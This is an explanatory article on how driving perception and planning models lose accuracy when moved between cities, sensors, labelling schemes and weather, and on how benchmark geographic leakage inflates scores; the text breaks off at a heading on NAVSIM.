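# Driving perception models moved between cities, climates and road conventions

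## What changes when a driving perception model moves to a new place?

A driving perception model is a learned system that turns data from a vehicle's cameras, radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points) into a description of nearby objects, the road layout and the space free to drive in. Robotaxis and many driver-assistance systems rely on such models. Developers train these models on labelled recordings of drives. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) observed that most driving datasets came from a handful of cities within one country, typically in similar weather. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) still describes the coverage of the standard datasets as often limited to a small number of cities or regions. A model can therefore work well on streets like those in its training data and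 lose accuracy elsewhere.

The source is the place or conditions in which the training data was collected, and the target is the place or conditions in which the model is later tested or used. The two may differ in city, time of day, or whether the roads are wet. Domain adaptation means adjusting a source-trained model to a target, usually with few or no labels from the target.

### What the model outputs, and how the output reaches the planner

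Perception models usually output each object as a 3D box with a class and a confidence score. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, describes each box with seven numbers: three coordinates for the centre, plus length, width, height and heading angle. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced another widely used dataset, also requires the object's velocity and an attribute such as sitting or standing.

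Bounding boxes suit cars and people but not road surfaces or vegetation. For those, a segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a LiDAR cloud. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of images with pixels labelled in 30 classes, and its benchmark scores 19 of them.

A third output is the bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a top-down grid around the car that marks features such as road and pavement. To build this map from cameras alone, a model has to infer how far away each part of the scene is, so the cameras' height and angle matter a lot.

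In the traditional design, the perception model passes boxes and maps to a prediction module, which forecasts where other road users will go. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller converts it into steering and acceleration. If the perception model misses a cyclist, the planner cannot account for them. If it places a parked car a metre too far into the road, the planner may brake or swerve unnecessarily.

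Developers, by contrast, train an end-to-end driving model as one system from sensor data to planned path. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many influential end-to-end models still keep intermediate outputs such as BEV features, object representations and occupancy maps (which mark the space that objects fill), and that training ties these outputs to the final driving behaviour.

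UniAD, a model often used in later comparisons, shows how perception affects planning. As *LaWanle* (2026) describes it, UniAD plans with a single query, a learned vector that collects information. The model builds this query from its tracking and motion-forecasting results for the car itself and from one of three command vectors. The query then draws on the BEV features, and the model outputs a three-second path of six points, 0.5 seconds apart. Finally, an optimiser moves these points away from areas where the model predicts other objects. Perception errors can therefore enter the plan through both the BEV features and the predicted occupancy. *Divide and Merge* (2025), a paper on motion and semantic learning, argues that UniAD benefits more from better perception than SparseDrive, a rival planner, does because of this explicit collision step. The link between perception and planning is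 still incomplete, because the optimiser ignores the drivable area that UniAD computes.

A lower perception score does not directly measure worse driving. Guan and colleagues warn that perception modules may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. Missing a car far behind the vehicle can lower a detection score as much as missing a pedestrian just ahead.

### What can differ between two places

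The most visible change is in how things look. Caesar and colleagues chose Boston and Singapore partly because vegetation, buildings, vehicles and road markings differ between them. A tree should get the same label in both cities, even though the pixels showing it differ.

Places also differ in how often the same objects occur, sometimes even within one country. Cordts and colleagues counted an average of 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles per image in Cityscapes, which shows dense inner-city traffic. They counted only 0.8 people and 4.1 vehicles per image in KITTI, which shows less busy suburban scenes from the German city of Karlsruhe. Training on quiet streets gives a model fewer examples of crowds and of people who partly hide one another.

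The new place may have vehicles, signs or animals that the training data have no label for, or unfamiliar varieties of a known class, such as much longer cars. Even large datasets have few examples of some classes. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest, and Cityscapes leaves its rarest classes out of the benchmark.

Road layout and rules affect BEV maps, prediction and planning more than they affect the box around a parked car. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists differences in road geometry, how lanes connect, which side of the road traffic drives on, and the interactions that follow from these. Local habits also matter. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), the nuPlan dataset paper, mentions double parking in Boston, unusual precedence patterns for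 left turns in Pittsburgh, crowded pick-up points at Las Vegas casinos and left-hand traffic in Singapore. Left-hand traffic means that vehicles keep to the left of the road, whichever side the steering wheel is on.

Weather and light differ between places on average, but they also vary within each place. If a model trained on sunny days in Phoenix does badly on rainy nights in Singapore, the cause may be mostly the rain and darkness rather than the city. A fair comparison of cities needs similar weather and light in each city, or separate scores for each condition.

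A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, light, speeds and area, in which its developer intends it to work. A new city may fall inside the stated ODD and still differ in ways the description omits, so the ODD matters to any argument that the system is safe there.

### Changed sensors and changed labels

Much of the research on new places involves training a model on one public dataset and testing it on another, which changes the equipment as well as the country. Wang and colleagues list one 64-beam LiDAR for KITTI, one 32-beam LiDAR for nuScenes, and a 64-beam roof LiDAR plus four other units for Waymo Open. Sun and colleagues count an average of about 120,000 points per frame in KITTI, 34,000 in nuScenes and 177,000 in Waymo Open. A distant car may return many points to one sensor and only a few to another. Cameras also vary in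 resolution, field of view and mounting position.

Labelling rules also differ between datasets, and this alone can lower a model's accuracy, even when the sensors and streets are similar. Wang and colleagues found that Waymo Open puts all vehicles in one class. A model trained on it will tend to label trucks as cars, and each of these counts as a false alarm on a dataset that separates the two. Argoverse, a dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh, labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks.

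A performance drop between KITTI and nuScenes combines the effects of at least three changes, in place, sensors and labels. Only a further experiment, or a dataset that holds two of them constant, can separate these effects.

### How researchers score perception and planning

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of a predicted and a true region, divided by the area or volume that the two cover together. For labelled pixels, Cordts and colleagues compute it over the whole test set as

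IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to a class, FP those it wrongly gives to the class and FN those of the class that it misses. The mean over classes is mIoU. Every class has equal weight in this mean, so a collapse on one rare class can lower mIoU noticeably while most of the image stays correct. Within a class, large objects dominate, because each pixel counts the same. The measure also works for BEV maps: *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) takes mIoU over seven BEV classes.

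IoU often determines whether a predicted box counts as a correct detection. If a car covers 4 by 2 metres on the ground and the predicted box is the right size but half a metre too far forward, the overlap is 7 square metres and the combined area is 9, so the IoU is 0.78. With an error of one metre, it falls to 0.6. Wang and colleagues require an IoU above 0.7 for cars, so only the first box would count.

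Average precision (AP) combines missed objects and false alarms. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. If one accepts only boxes with high confidence scores, precision usually rises and recall falls. AP summarises the whole trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Sun and colleagues define it as

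AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) | r′ ≥ r} dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The maximum smooths out dips in the curve. The mean of AP over classes is mAP.

In nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU. The final mAP averages over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and over ten classes. They chose distance partly because a small position error can reduce the IoU of a pedestrian or bicycle to zero, and partly to keep size and orientation out of the score. AP values from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, since a model that gets every car's position right but every car's length wrong could do well on nuScenes and poorly under an IoU limit of 0.7.

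For planning, the simplest measure is the distance in metres between a planned point and the point the human driver reached at the same moment, often called L2 error. According to *ActiveAD* (2024), UniAD's three-second figure is the error at exactly three seconds, while the figures for the planners ST-P3 and VAD are averages of the errors up to that time. If the errors at the six half-second steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 metres, the same path gets 1.2 metres under UniAD's convention and about 0.57 metres under the other.

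Distance from the human path also punishes safe alternatives, such as passing an obstacle a little earlier. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for planned paths, instead simulates four seconds of driving along the plan while other road users move as recorded. Its score for a scene is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC stands for no at-fault collision, and DAC measures whether the car stays in the drivable area. A failure on either normally sets the whole score to zero, though hitting a static object only halves it. EP measures progress, TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. A later version adds checks for traffic lights, lane keeping and driving direction.

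### Measuring the gap

Researchers train a source-only model on the source and test it on the target without adaptation. A target-trained model, which many papers call the oracle, learns from labels in the target and serves as the upper reference. The domain gap is the target-trained model's score on the target minus the source-only model's. *Cross-modal Learning for Domain Adaptation in 3D Semantic Segmentation* (2021) reports it this way, as oracle minus baseline.

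An invented example shows why both scores must come from the target. A detector trained in city A scores 72 AP in city A and 50 AP in city B. A detector trained in city B scores only 64 AP there, perhaps because the streets are more crowded. The domain gap is therefore 64 − 50 = 14 points. The other 8 points of the first detector's 22-point drop arise because city B is a harder test, and adaptation to city B should not be expected to recover them.

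Now suppose an adaptation method lifts the first detector to 57 AP in city B. *ST3D* (2021) expresses such a gain as a share of the gap:

closed gap = (adapted − source-only) / (target-trained − source-only) × 100%.

Here that is 7 / 14, or 50 percent.

The size of the gap depends on the upper reference. If the target has few labelled scenes, the target-trained model may be weak, and the gap will look small. If its test scenes come from streets that also appear in its training data (geographic leakage), its score will be too high and the gap too large. Papers also choose different references. *CityGen* (2026) trains its source-only model on Singapore and tests it on Boston, but its reference model is trained on both cities, so the gap includes the benefit of a larger training set.

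### Where the main datasets come from

KITTI is the oldest relevant dataset. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes its six hours of driving through city streets, rural areas and freeways. The table compares KITTI with its main successors.

| Dataset | Places | Light and weather | What it lacks | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe and surroundings, Germany | Daytime on five days in September and October 2011 | Night, rain, fog and snow; any second region | Geiger and colleagues |
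| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly in Germany, some in neighbouring countries | Daytime, spring to autumn | Night, winter, heavy rain and snow; LiDAR | Cordts and colleagues |
| nuScenes | Boston and three districts of Singapore | Day and night; sun, cloud and rain | Snow; any third city | Caesar and colleagues |
| nuPlan | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore | No night or heavy rain | Night and heavy rain; published sensor data for about 90% of its 1,282 hours | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
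| NAVSIM | The four nuPlan cities | As in nuPlan | The same conditions as nuPlan; most routine driving, which a filter removes | *NAVSIM* |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View | Day, night and dawn; some rain | Left-hand traffic; any country but the United States; separate classes for cars and trucks | Sun and colleagues |

A dataset's list of cities can make its data look more varied than it is. Of the 798 training scenes in Waymo Open, 409 come from San Francisco and only 103 from Mountain View, and 79 were recorded at night. In nuScenes, rain makes up 19.4 percent of the labelled frames and night 11.6 percent, which leaves little data for testing a model on rainy nights in one of its two cities. The object labels in nuPlan come from an automatic system instead of human annotators. If that system were less accurate in one city, its errors would affect any comparison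 based on those labels.

Much broader datasets now exist. Alam and colleagues list an NVIDIA dataset with 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries, and their own dataset, CROWD, covers 238 countries and territories with dashcam video from YouTube. An existing detector produced CROWD's bounding boxes, and Alam and colleagues caution against treating them as validated ground truth. CROWD can supply varied training images, but measuring how many objects a model misses in a given country would require further labelling.

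Consistent equipment matters more than broad coverage for isolating the effect of a place. Caesar and colleagues drove two Renault Zoe cars with identical sensor layouts in Boston and Singapore, and used the same set of classes for both cities. This removes the main differences in sensors and labels, but buildings, vegetation, vehicles, road markings and the driving side still change together.

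## How much accuracy is lost between Boston and Singapore?

Much of the usable public evidence on moving a model between two cities comes from nuScenes, whose Boston and Singapore scenes share one sensor layout and one set of labelling rules. The size of the loss depends on the task. Models that only classify LiDAR points lose about 11 to 17 points of mIoU when moved from Boston to Singapore. A model that draws a road map from camera images lost more than 30 points when moved from Singapore to Boston, though that comparison may be flawed. A planner trained only in Boston strayed 1.7 to 2.2 times as far from the human driver's path in Singapore as in Boston.

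### What each city contributes

nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with labels for two frames per second. The Boston scenes come from the Seaport district, and the Singapore scenes from One-North, Queenstown and Holland Village. Jaritz, Vu and colleagues (2019), in *xMUDA*, split the labelled frames by city to test a domain adaptation method of that name. Boston supplies 15,695 training frames and 3,090 frames of the official validation set, and Singapore supplies 12,435 and 2,929.

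Man, Gui and Wang (2023) point out in *DualCross* that all the Boston driving took place by day, while the Singapore scenes include both day and night. The 602 night frames in the official validation set must therefore all come from Singapore, where they make up about a fifth of the validation frames. This is a weakness of the split, because a model trained in Boston and tested in Singapore encounters both a new city and night driving for the first time. Darkness cannot explain a loss in the other direction, because the Boston test scenes are all in daylight, which the Singapore training data also includes.

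### Naming points that LiDAR has already located

xMUDA uses two networks, one for the front camera image and one for the LiDAR cloud. Both assign a class to each LiDAR point. The camera network does this by reading off its prediction at the pixel where the point falls in the image. A combined score comes from averaging the two networks' class probabilities. Neither network has to work out where anything is, since the LiDAR has already measured it.

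*Cross-modal Learning for Domain Adaptation in 3D Semantic Segmentation*, the longer follow-up from 2021, has more detailed results. The table gives mIoU on the target for the source-only model, then for the target-trained model, with the domain gap in brackets. Some gaps are 0.1 off the difference between the rounded scores.

| Change | Camera | LiDAR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 58.4 / 75.4 (17.0) | 62.8 / 76.0 (13.3) | 68.2 / 79.6 (11.5) |
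| Day to night, within nuScenes | 47.8 / 61.5 (13.6) | 68.8 / 69.8 (1.1) | 63.3 / 69.2 (5.9) |
| A2D2 to SemanticKITTI | 34.2 / 59.3 (25.1) | 35.9 / 71.9 (36.0) | 40.4 / 73.6 (33.2) |
| Virtual KITTI to SemanticKITTI | 26.8 / 66.3 (39.5) | 42.0 / 78.4 (36.4) | 42.2 / 80.1 (37.9) |

With both sensors combined, moving a model from A2D2 to SemanticKITTI reduces accuracy almost three times as much as moving it from Boston to Singapore. The ratio is rough because the two tests use different sets of classes, but the paper attributes the A2D2 gap mainly to sensor resolution. Audi's A2D2 dataset was recorded with three 16-beam LiDAR units, while SemanticKITTI labels the points in KITTI's 64-beam scans. Studies that change dataset and country together can therefore greatly overstate the effect of the country.

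The night row helps separate the effect of the city from that of darkness. LiDAR supplies its own light and loses only 1.1 points at night, so darkness can hardly explain its 13.3-point gap in Singapore. If darkness lowers the camera's score by 13.6 points on a fifth of the frames, it accounts for about 3 of the 17 points the camera loses in Singapore. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the mIoU of a test set is not an average over its frames, but it suggests that both sensors lose roughly 13 or 14 points because of the place.

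Whether the camera or LiDAR loses more accuracy depends on the labels. In the 2019 paper, Jaritz and colleagues took their labels from 3D boxes, merged the objects into four groups and called everything else background. LiDAR then lost more than the camera, with a gap of 17.3 points against 13.0, and the gap for the two combined was 10.3. The paper gives the example of delivery motorcycles with a storage box on the back, which are common in Singapore but not in the United States and can resemble a larger vehicle in 3D shape. The combined gap differed much less between the two papers, at 10.3 points in the 2019 paper and 11.5 in the other.

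Several details of the set-up could affect these gaps. The Singapore-trained reference learned from only 9,665 frames, because the researchers set aside the other 2,770 Singapore training frames for validation. The Boston model learned from 15,695. With as much data, the reference would probably have scored higher, widening the gap. The researchers also used the Singapore validation frames to choose which saved version of each model to test, which helped the source-only model in a way that would not be possible in a city without labels. However, the Singapore training and test frames come from the same three districts and may show some of the same streets, which would inflate the reference's score. The net effect is unknown, but these are the only results here that compare a source-only model with one trained only on target data.

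### Detecting objects with cameras

*CityGen* introduces CityTransfer, the most recent benchmark for this pair of cities. It tests transfer from Singapore to Boston on three tasks, each with a different camera-based model: StreamPETR for object detection, Cross-View Transformer for BEV maps and UniAD for planning.

| Task | Measure | Trained on Singapore | Trained on both cities | Change relative to the reference |
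|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | mAP | 10.18 | 16.45 | 38% lower |
| BEV map | mIoU | 43.47 | 76.01 | 43% lower |
| Planning | Path error, metres | 1.045 | 0.871 | 20% higher |
| Planning | Collision rate | 0.442% | 0.373% | 18% higher |

The reference models trained on more frames, 28,130 against 12,435, but another experiment in the paper suggests that including Boston frames mattered much more than having more frames overall. For models that also trained on synthetic images, halving the real Singapore data lowered detection by only 0.6 mAP and the map score by about 2 points.

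The very low detection scores are a bigger worry. In *DA-BEV*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained PETR, an older relative of StreamPETR, on Singapore alone and measured 16.51 mAP in Boston. That is slightly better than CityTransfer's reference, which had trained on Boston as well. The two papers may have used different Boston test frames, but the similar scores suggest that CityTransfer's detector could have performed much better. A 6-point gap between two weak detectors is a poor guide to how many points a strong one would lose.

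Jiang and colleagues did not train a reference model on Boston, so their result does not measure the domain gap, but it does show which objects cause trouble. Their rain test, for which PETR trained on dry scenes from both cities and reached 24.75 mAP, is a useful comparison. Cars scored about 41 AP in both tests, but rarer objects scored much lower in Boston than in the rain: trucks 8.5 against 18.2, barriers 11.2 against 38.1, bicycles 5.8 against 21.6 and motorcycles 4.1 against 13.2. Pedestrians had a smaller drop, from 33.3 to 28.6, and traffic cones scored higher in Boston. The scenes differ, so these are not exact losses, but a detector may miss many of the bicycles it used to find even if it still finds most of the cars.

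PETR and every adaptation method in the paper scored zero on trailers and construction vehicles in Boston. Trailers also scored zero in the night test, whose scenes all come from Singapore. This is probably because Singapore has very few trailers to learn from. Leaving out the two zero classes would raise PETR's mean score in Boston from 16.5 to 20.6, so a good part of the low mean comes from the mix of vehicles rather than from changes in how familiar vehicles look.

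Changing the cameras again reduces accuracy more than changing the city. Jiang and colleagues also trained PETR on Lyft, a California dataset with a different camera system, and tested it on nuScenes. It reached 10.0 mAP over six classes, compared with 19.7 over the same classes when moved from Singapore to Boston.

### Drawing the road layout

CityTransfer's map result is the largest loss in the nuScenes city tests, at 32.5 points, but it may also have the most serious flaw. The paper describes the test set as "all Boston scenes" in one place and as held out in another. If the test set literally included all Boston scenes, the reference model was tested on images from its own training set. This probably didn't happen for detection, because the reference model would likely have scored well above 16 mAP on images it had trained on. The map reference model scored 76, which is high enough that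 overlap remains possible.

Other map tests have no reference model, so they avoid this problem but cannot measure a domain gap. *HierDAMap* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a camera-based model to label the ground within 50 metres of the car. These are the model's source-only IoU scores.

| Class | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston | Dry to rain | Day to night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
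| Drivable area | 40.2 | 44.7 | 67.1 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 6.3 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 2.2 |
| Walkway | 7.0 | 11.5 | 35.8 | 4.3 |
| Stop line | 1.9 | 4.2 | 23.4 | 4.4 |
| Car park | 0.7 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Lane divider | 9.7 | 8.4 | 25.1 | 9.2 |
| Mean | 10.9 | 11.9 | 34.2 | 8.8 |

The rain column can serve as a rough baseline, since the model had trained on dry scenes from both cities. The mean score in an unfamiliar city is about two thirds lower than that baseline. The baseline may be too high, because some of the rainy streets could also appear in the dry training scenes. The Singapore-to-Boston column is the most informative, because the model trained on day and night scenes and was tested in daylight, yet its mean score was only 11.9.

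The lower mean at night is weak evidence that night reduces accuracy more than a change of city does. Every method in the paper scored 0.0 on car parks at night, possibly because the night test contains hardly any, and a zero in one of six classes lowers the mean noticeably. The effects of night and city are also partly mixed, since a fifth of the Singapore validation frames are dark.

Li and colleagues ran a second test with a finer grid and only three classes of line: road boundaries, crossings and lane dividers. The source-only model scored 10.8 from Boston to Singapore, 6.4 in the other direction, 16.8 in rain and 6.5 at night. They also moved this model between nuScenes and Argoverse, whose cameras differ in number, type and position. It scored 4.7 on Argoverse after training on nuScenes and 9.4 the other way round. Unlike detection and point labelling, mapping shows little difference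 between a new city and a new dataset. This is probably only because accuracy in a new city is already so low, with an IoU near zero for crossings, that a harder test cannot lower it much further.

### Why maps suffer more than recognition

In an image, a crossing looks like a crossing whether it is 15 or 25 metres away. On a map, it has to end up in the right place. The models of Li and of Man and colleagues both build on a design called Lift, Splat, Shoot (LSS), which gets from one to the other in four steps:

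1. A network extracts features from each camera image and predicts, for every small patch, how likely each of a series of distances is. Man and colleagues use steps of one metre between 4 and 45 metres.
2. The model places the patch's features at all of these distances along the line of sight, weighted by their probability.
3. Using the camera's known position and angle, it collects the features into the cells of a top-down grid. In both papers' main tests, a cell is half a metre across.
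4. A second network assigns classes to the cells.

If the predicted distance is wrong, the features of a crossing are placed in the wrong cells, even when the crossing is correctly recognised. Li and colleagues argue that distance prediction is hard to adapt because there is nothing to check the predictions against in an unlabelled city. xMUDA's networks do not have this problem because they label points whose positions the LiDAR has measured.

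Thin shapes lose the most IoU from such errors. If a model places everything half a metre too far forward, a stretch of road 10 metres long still has an IoU of 9.5 / 10.5, or 0.90, but a stop line half a metre deep has an IoU of zero. This fits the table, in which the scores for stop lines and crossings fall almost to zero while the drivable area keeps much of its score.

But small shifts cannot explain why the score for drivable area falls from 67 to 40 or 45. A map model also has to label ground that is far away or hidden behind other vehicles. It can only infer what is there from how roads usually look in the one city it was trained on. Wider junctions, different kerbs or traffic on the other side of the road would all make those inferences less accurate.

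BEV features also depend on the camera set-up, as Jiang and colleagues stress, but that should matter much more between Lyft and nuScenes than between Boston and Singapore.

Some evidence suggests that errors in distance estimates cause the loss, but the results are mixed. When Man and colleagues added LiDAR distances as a training signal to one adaptation method, its road IoU in Singapore rose from 31.4 to 42.8. In their night test, adding the same signal without any adaptation lowered vehicle IoU from 6.7 to 6.4.

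Accuracy also drops for vehicles when a model has to place them on the same grid as roads and lane markings. After moving from Boston to Singapore, the unadapted LSS model of Man and colleagues scored 17.6 IoU for vehicles, 38.2 for roads and 10.6 for lane markings, compared with 27.8, 71.0 and 16.8 in their rain test. The scores for vehicles and lane markings are both 37 percent lower, and the score for roads is 46 percent lower. CityTransfer shows a similar pattern, with detection down by 38 percent and maps by 43 percent, although the two drops differ fivefold in points. The loss in xMUDA is only 14 to 23 percent of the reference. The larger difference therefore seems to be between naming things and locating them from camera images. Maps seem to lose somewhat more than objects because they contain so many thin lines and hidden areas.

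### Planned paths

CityTransfer's planning results appeared to worsen less than its map results. UniAD's average path error in Boston rose from 0.871 to 1.045 metres with only Singapore training data. The collision rate rose from 0.373 to 0.442 percent, which is too small a change to interpret. It corresponds to about two frames if the test used the 3,090 Boston validation frames. Three models trained without any real Boston data had lower collision rates than the reference, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

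A newer test in the opposite direction found a larger effect. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), Fang, Cui and colleagues trained the end-to-end model SparseDrive only on data from Boston and tested it in all four districts. Errors are averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

| District | Path error, metres | Collision rate |
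|---|---|---|
| Boston Seaport | 0.61 | 0.01% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 | 0.45% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 | 0.10% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 | 0.51% |

Fang and colleagues did not train a reference model on Singapore, so the table alone is not enough to tell whether Singapore is simply harder to drive in. However, the published version of SparseDrive, which had trained on both cities, had an average error of only 0.63 metres on nuScenes even under heavy synthetic fog. Nearly half of the validation frames come from Singapore. If that model had been off by more than a metre there, as the Boston-only model was, its Boston error would have to be around 0.2 metres, far below the Boston-only model's 0.61 metres. Synthetic snow raised the published model's error to 0.85 metres, but the Boston-only model had a larger error in every Singapore district even without snow. Most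 of the extra error in Singapore therefore probably comes from the lack of Singapore training data.

The differences between the Singapore districts are harder to explain, because the paper does not report day and night separately and the dark scenes may be spread unevenly over the three districts. Queenstown and One-North have almost the same path error but very different collision rates. The Boston collision rate is so low that it may come from a single frame, so saying that collisions became 10 or 50 times as frequent would be misleading.

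Path error can also be low in the most dangerous situations. Fang and colleagues picked out Singapore scenes in which road users interact closely, which made up less than 5 percent of the test data. In these scenes, the Boston-trained model had a path error of 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts as a whole, but a collision rate of 1.15 percent, more than twice the highest district rate. Small numbers make these collision rates unreliable too. Synthetic fog appeared to cut the rate in the same scenes to 0.51 percent, which is unlikely to be a real benefit of fog.

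### How far one pair of cities can be generalised

Boston and Singapore are only one pair of cities, and a rather extreme one. They differ in so many ways that even a perfect measurement of the accuracy lost between them would not show which difference matters most or predict the loss for another pair, such as Boston and Pittsburgh.

The one comparison from another set of cities suggests a much smaller loss. *Cross-modal Learning for Domain Adaptation in 3D Semantic Segmentation* includes a test on Waymo Open that moves a model trained in sunny San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View to rainy Kirkland, Washington. The largest gap for any sensor was 4.5 points, compared with 13.5 between Boston and Singapore in the same experiments. Neither gap was measured against a model trained on fully labelled data from the target city, so both are rougher than those in the main xMUDA table.

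The loss may be small despite the rain because Kirkland shares a country, a driving side and many vehicle types with the training cities. But the model also trained on 158,081 frames from three cities, about ten times as many frames as the Boston model, which trained on one city. Its labels came from object boxes, and everything outside them counted as background, so the task never required separating road from pavement.

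## Do standard benchmark scores hide the loss?

Standard benchmark scores often hide the loss. In the standard versions of nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and NAVSIM, between two fifths and nine tenths of the test scenes lie within a few metres of a training scene, so a model can score well partly by memorizing the street. When researchers kept the test streets out of training, map models lost about half their accuracy on nuScenes, and planners that use cameras or LiDAR lost 3.4 to 6.1 points out of 100 on NAVSIM. Published scores can therefore overstate how well a model will perform on unfamiliar streets, even in a city where it has trained.

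### How a model can remember a street

Suppose a recording car passes the same junction on Monday and Thursday, and the Monday drive goes into the training set and the Thursday drive into the test set. A detector still has to find the cars and pedestrians on Thursday because the traffic has changed, but the kerbs, lane lines and crossings are the same. During training, a model can learn to link the look of a building or traffic sign to the road map at that spot, then reproduce the map at test time without working out the layout from the image. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, compare this to finding one's position in a stored map, which is a different task from mapping an unknown road.

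Splitting the drives at random or by time can leave the same places in both the training and test sets, because recording cars cover a small area many times. The thousand scenes in nuScenes cover only about 5 square kilometres, and those in Argoverse 2 about 17, spread over six American cities. Both datasets were split mainly for object detection and motion forecasting, which only require that the same vehicle in the same position not appear in both sets. A geographic split instead assigns whole streets or districts to either training or testing. Roddick and Cipolla divided nuScenes this way in 2020, and *UniFusion* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added a split by city to guard against overfitting, but most researchers kept using the standard split.

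### Map models on separate streets

*StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the overlap by area, counting all ground within 30 metres of the car. The nuScenes validation scenes cover 0.92 square kilometres, and 85 percent of that area also appears in the training scenes, compared with 54 percent for Argoverse 2. Yuan and colleagues then trained three models on the standard splits and on geographic splits, which reduced the overlap to 11 percent for nuScenes and zero for Argoverse 2.

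These models draw lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as lines. A line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a limit, usually 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres, and mAP averages the results over limits and classes. On nuScenes, VectorMapNet fell from 40.9 to 18.0 mAP, MapTR from 48.7 to 20.9 and StreamMapNet from 62.9 to 33.9. On Argoverse 2, which has less overlap and more varied streets, the same models lost only 11 to 15 percent.

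Lilja and colleagues analysed the leakage in more detail and found that 85.5 percent of nuScenes and 41.9 percent of Argoverse 2 test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. They also made two kinds of geographic split, one that tests on new streets in the training cities and one that holds out whole cities or districts. The mAP scores below are for MapTRv2, a successor to MapTR.

| Dataset | Standard split | New streets, same cities | Held-out cities or districts |
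|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, nearly all of the loss appears when the model is tested on new streets, and moving to held-out districts lowers the score by only 5 more points. Moving to a held-out district is a smaller change than moving to a new city, because the training data always included Boston and at least one district of Singapore. The Argoverse 2 row is the better guide, since it holds out Pittsburgh, Miami or the other four cities in turn. On that dataset, new streets lower the score by about 10 points, and new cities lower it by about 10 more. Anyone who compares a standard score with a score from a new city will attribute both losses to the change of city. The Boston map score of 76 mIoU that *CityGen* uses as its reference may be too high for the same reason, since that model had trained on other drives through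 Boston.

Two further results from Lilja and colleagues suggest that memorisation is the cause. They retrained MapTRv2 with four times as many frames from the same drives, which raised its score by up to 24.9 mAP on the standard nuScenes split but by at most 0.7 on new streets. Extra views of a street seem to help a model mainly to recognise that street. They also show a scene in which MapTR, using camera images from a single moment, correctly drew a side road that was not visible in any image and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. The version trained on other streets drew neither.

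Memory of places need not explain the whole loss, however. The geographic split that Yuan and colleagues used for nuScenes also reduced the training area from 2.00 to 1.64 square kilometres, so the model had fewer streets to learn from. Streets far from the training data also tend to have less familiar shapes. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, found a correlation of 0.72 between a validation scene's distance from the training data and how much its road layout differs from the most similar training layout. To separate the two effects, they select near and far scenes with equally familiar layouts and compute

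localisation overfitting = (M_far − M_near) / M_near,

where M is the median error in the shape of the predicted lines. If the median error were 0.6 metres on near scenes and 0.9 metres on far ones, the score would be 0.5, and unfamiliar road shapes could not account for it. They measure sensitivity to new shapes separately, using only the far scenes.

Researchers have known about the leakage for three years, but many still report the standard scores. *Polymap* (2025) notes that most map methods do so, and *ReSMap* (2026) reports 84.9 mAP on the standard nuScenes split but acknowledges that this may overestimate performance elsewhere. ReSMap and *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) both add overhead images to the camera images. This makes leakage worse, because the overhead image of a street is identical in training and testing. AerialFusionMapNet scored 84.4 mAP on the standard split and 54.7 on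 a geographic one. It scored 54.0 on the few standard validation scenes outside the training area, which is good evidence that the standard score depends on testing in places the model saw in training.

Some newer work tests models as standard on streets kept out of the training data. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the split of Lilja and colleagues by default. Using camera images from a single moment, its model reached 30.1 mAP on nuScenes and 58.3 on Argoverse 2, compared with 26.7 and 53.1 for the older MapTRv2 design. The KITScenes dataset, from *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026), keeps the training, validation and test areas apart and also withholds the test maps from the public.

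### Planned paths on NAVSIM

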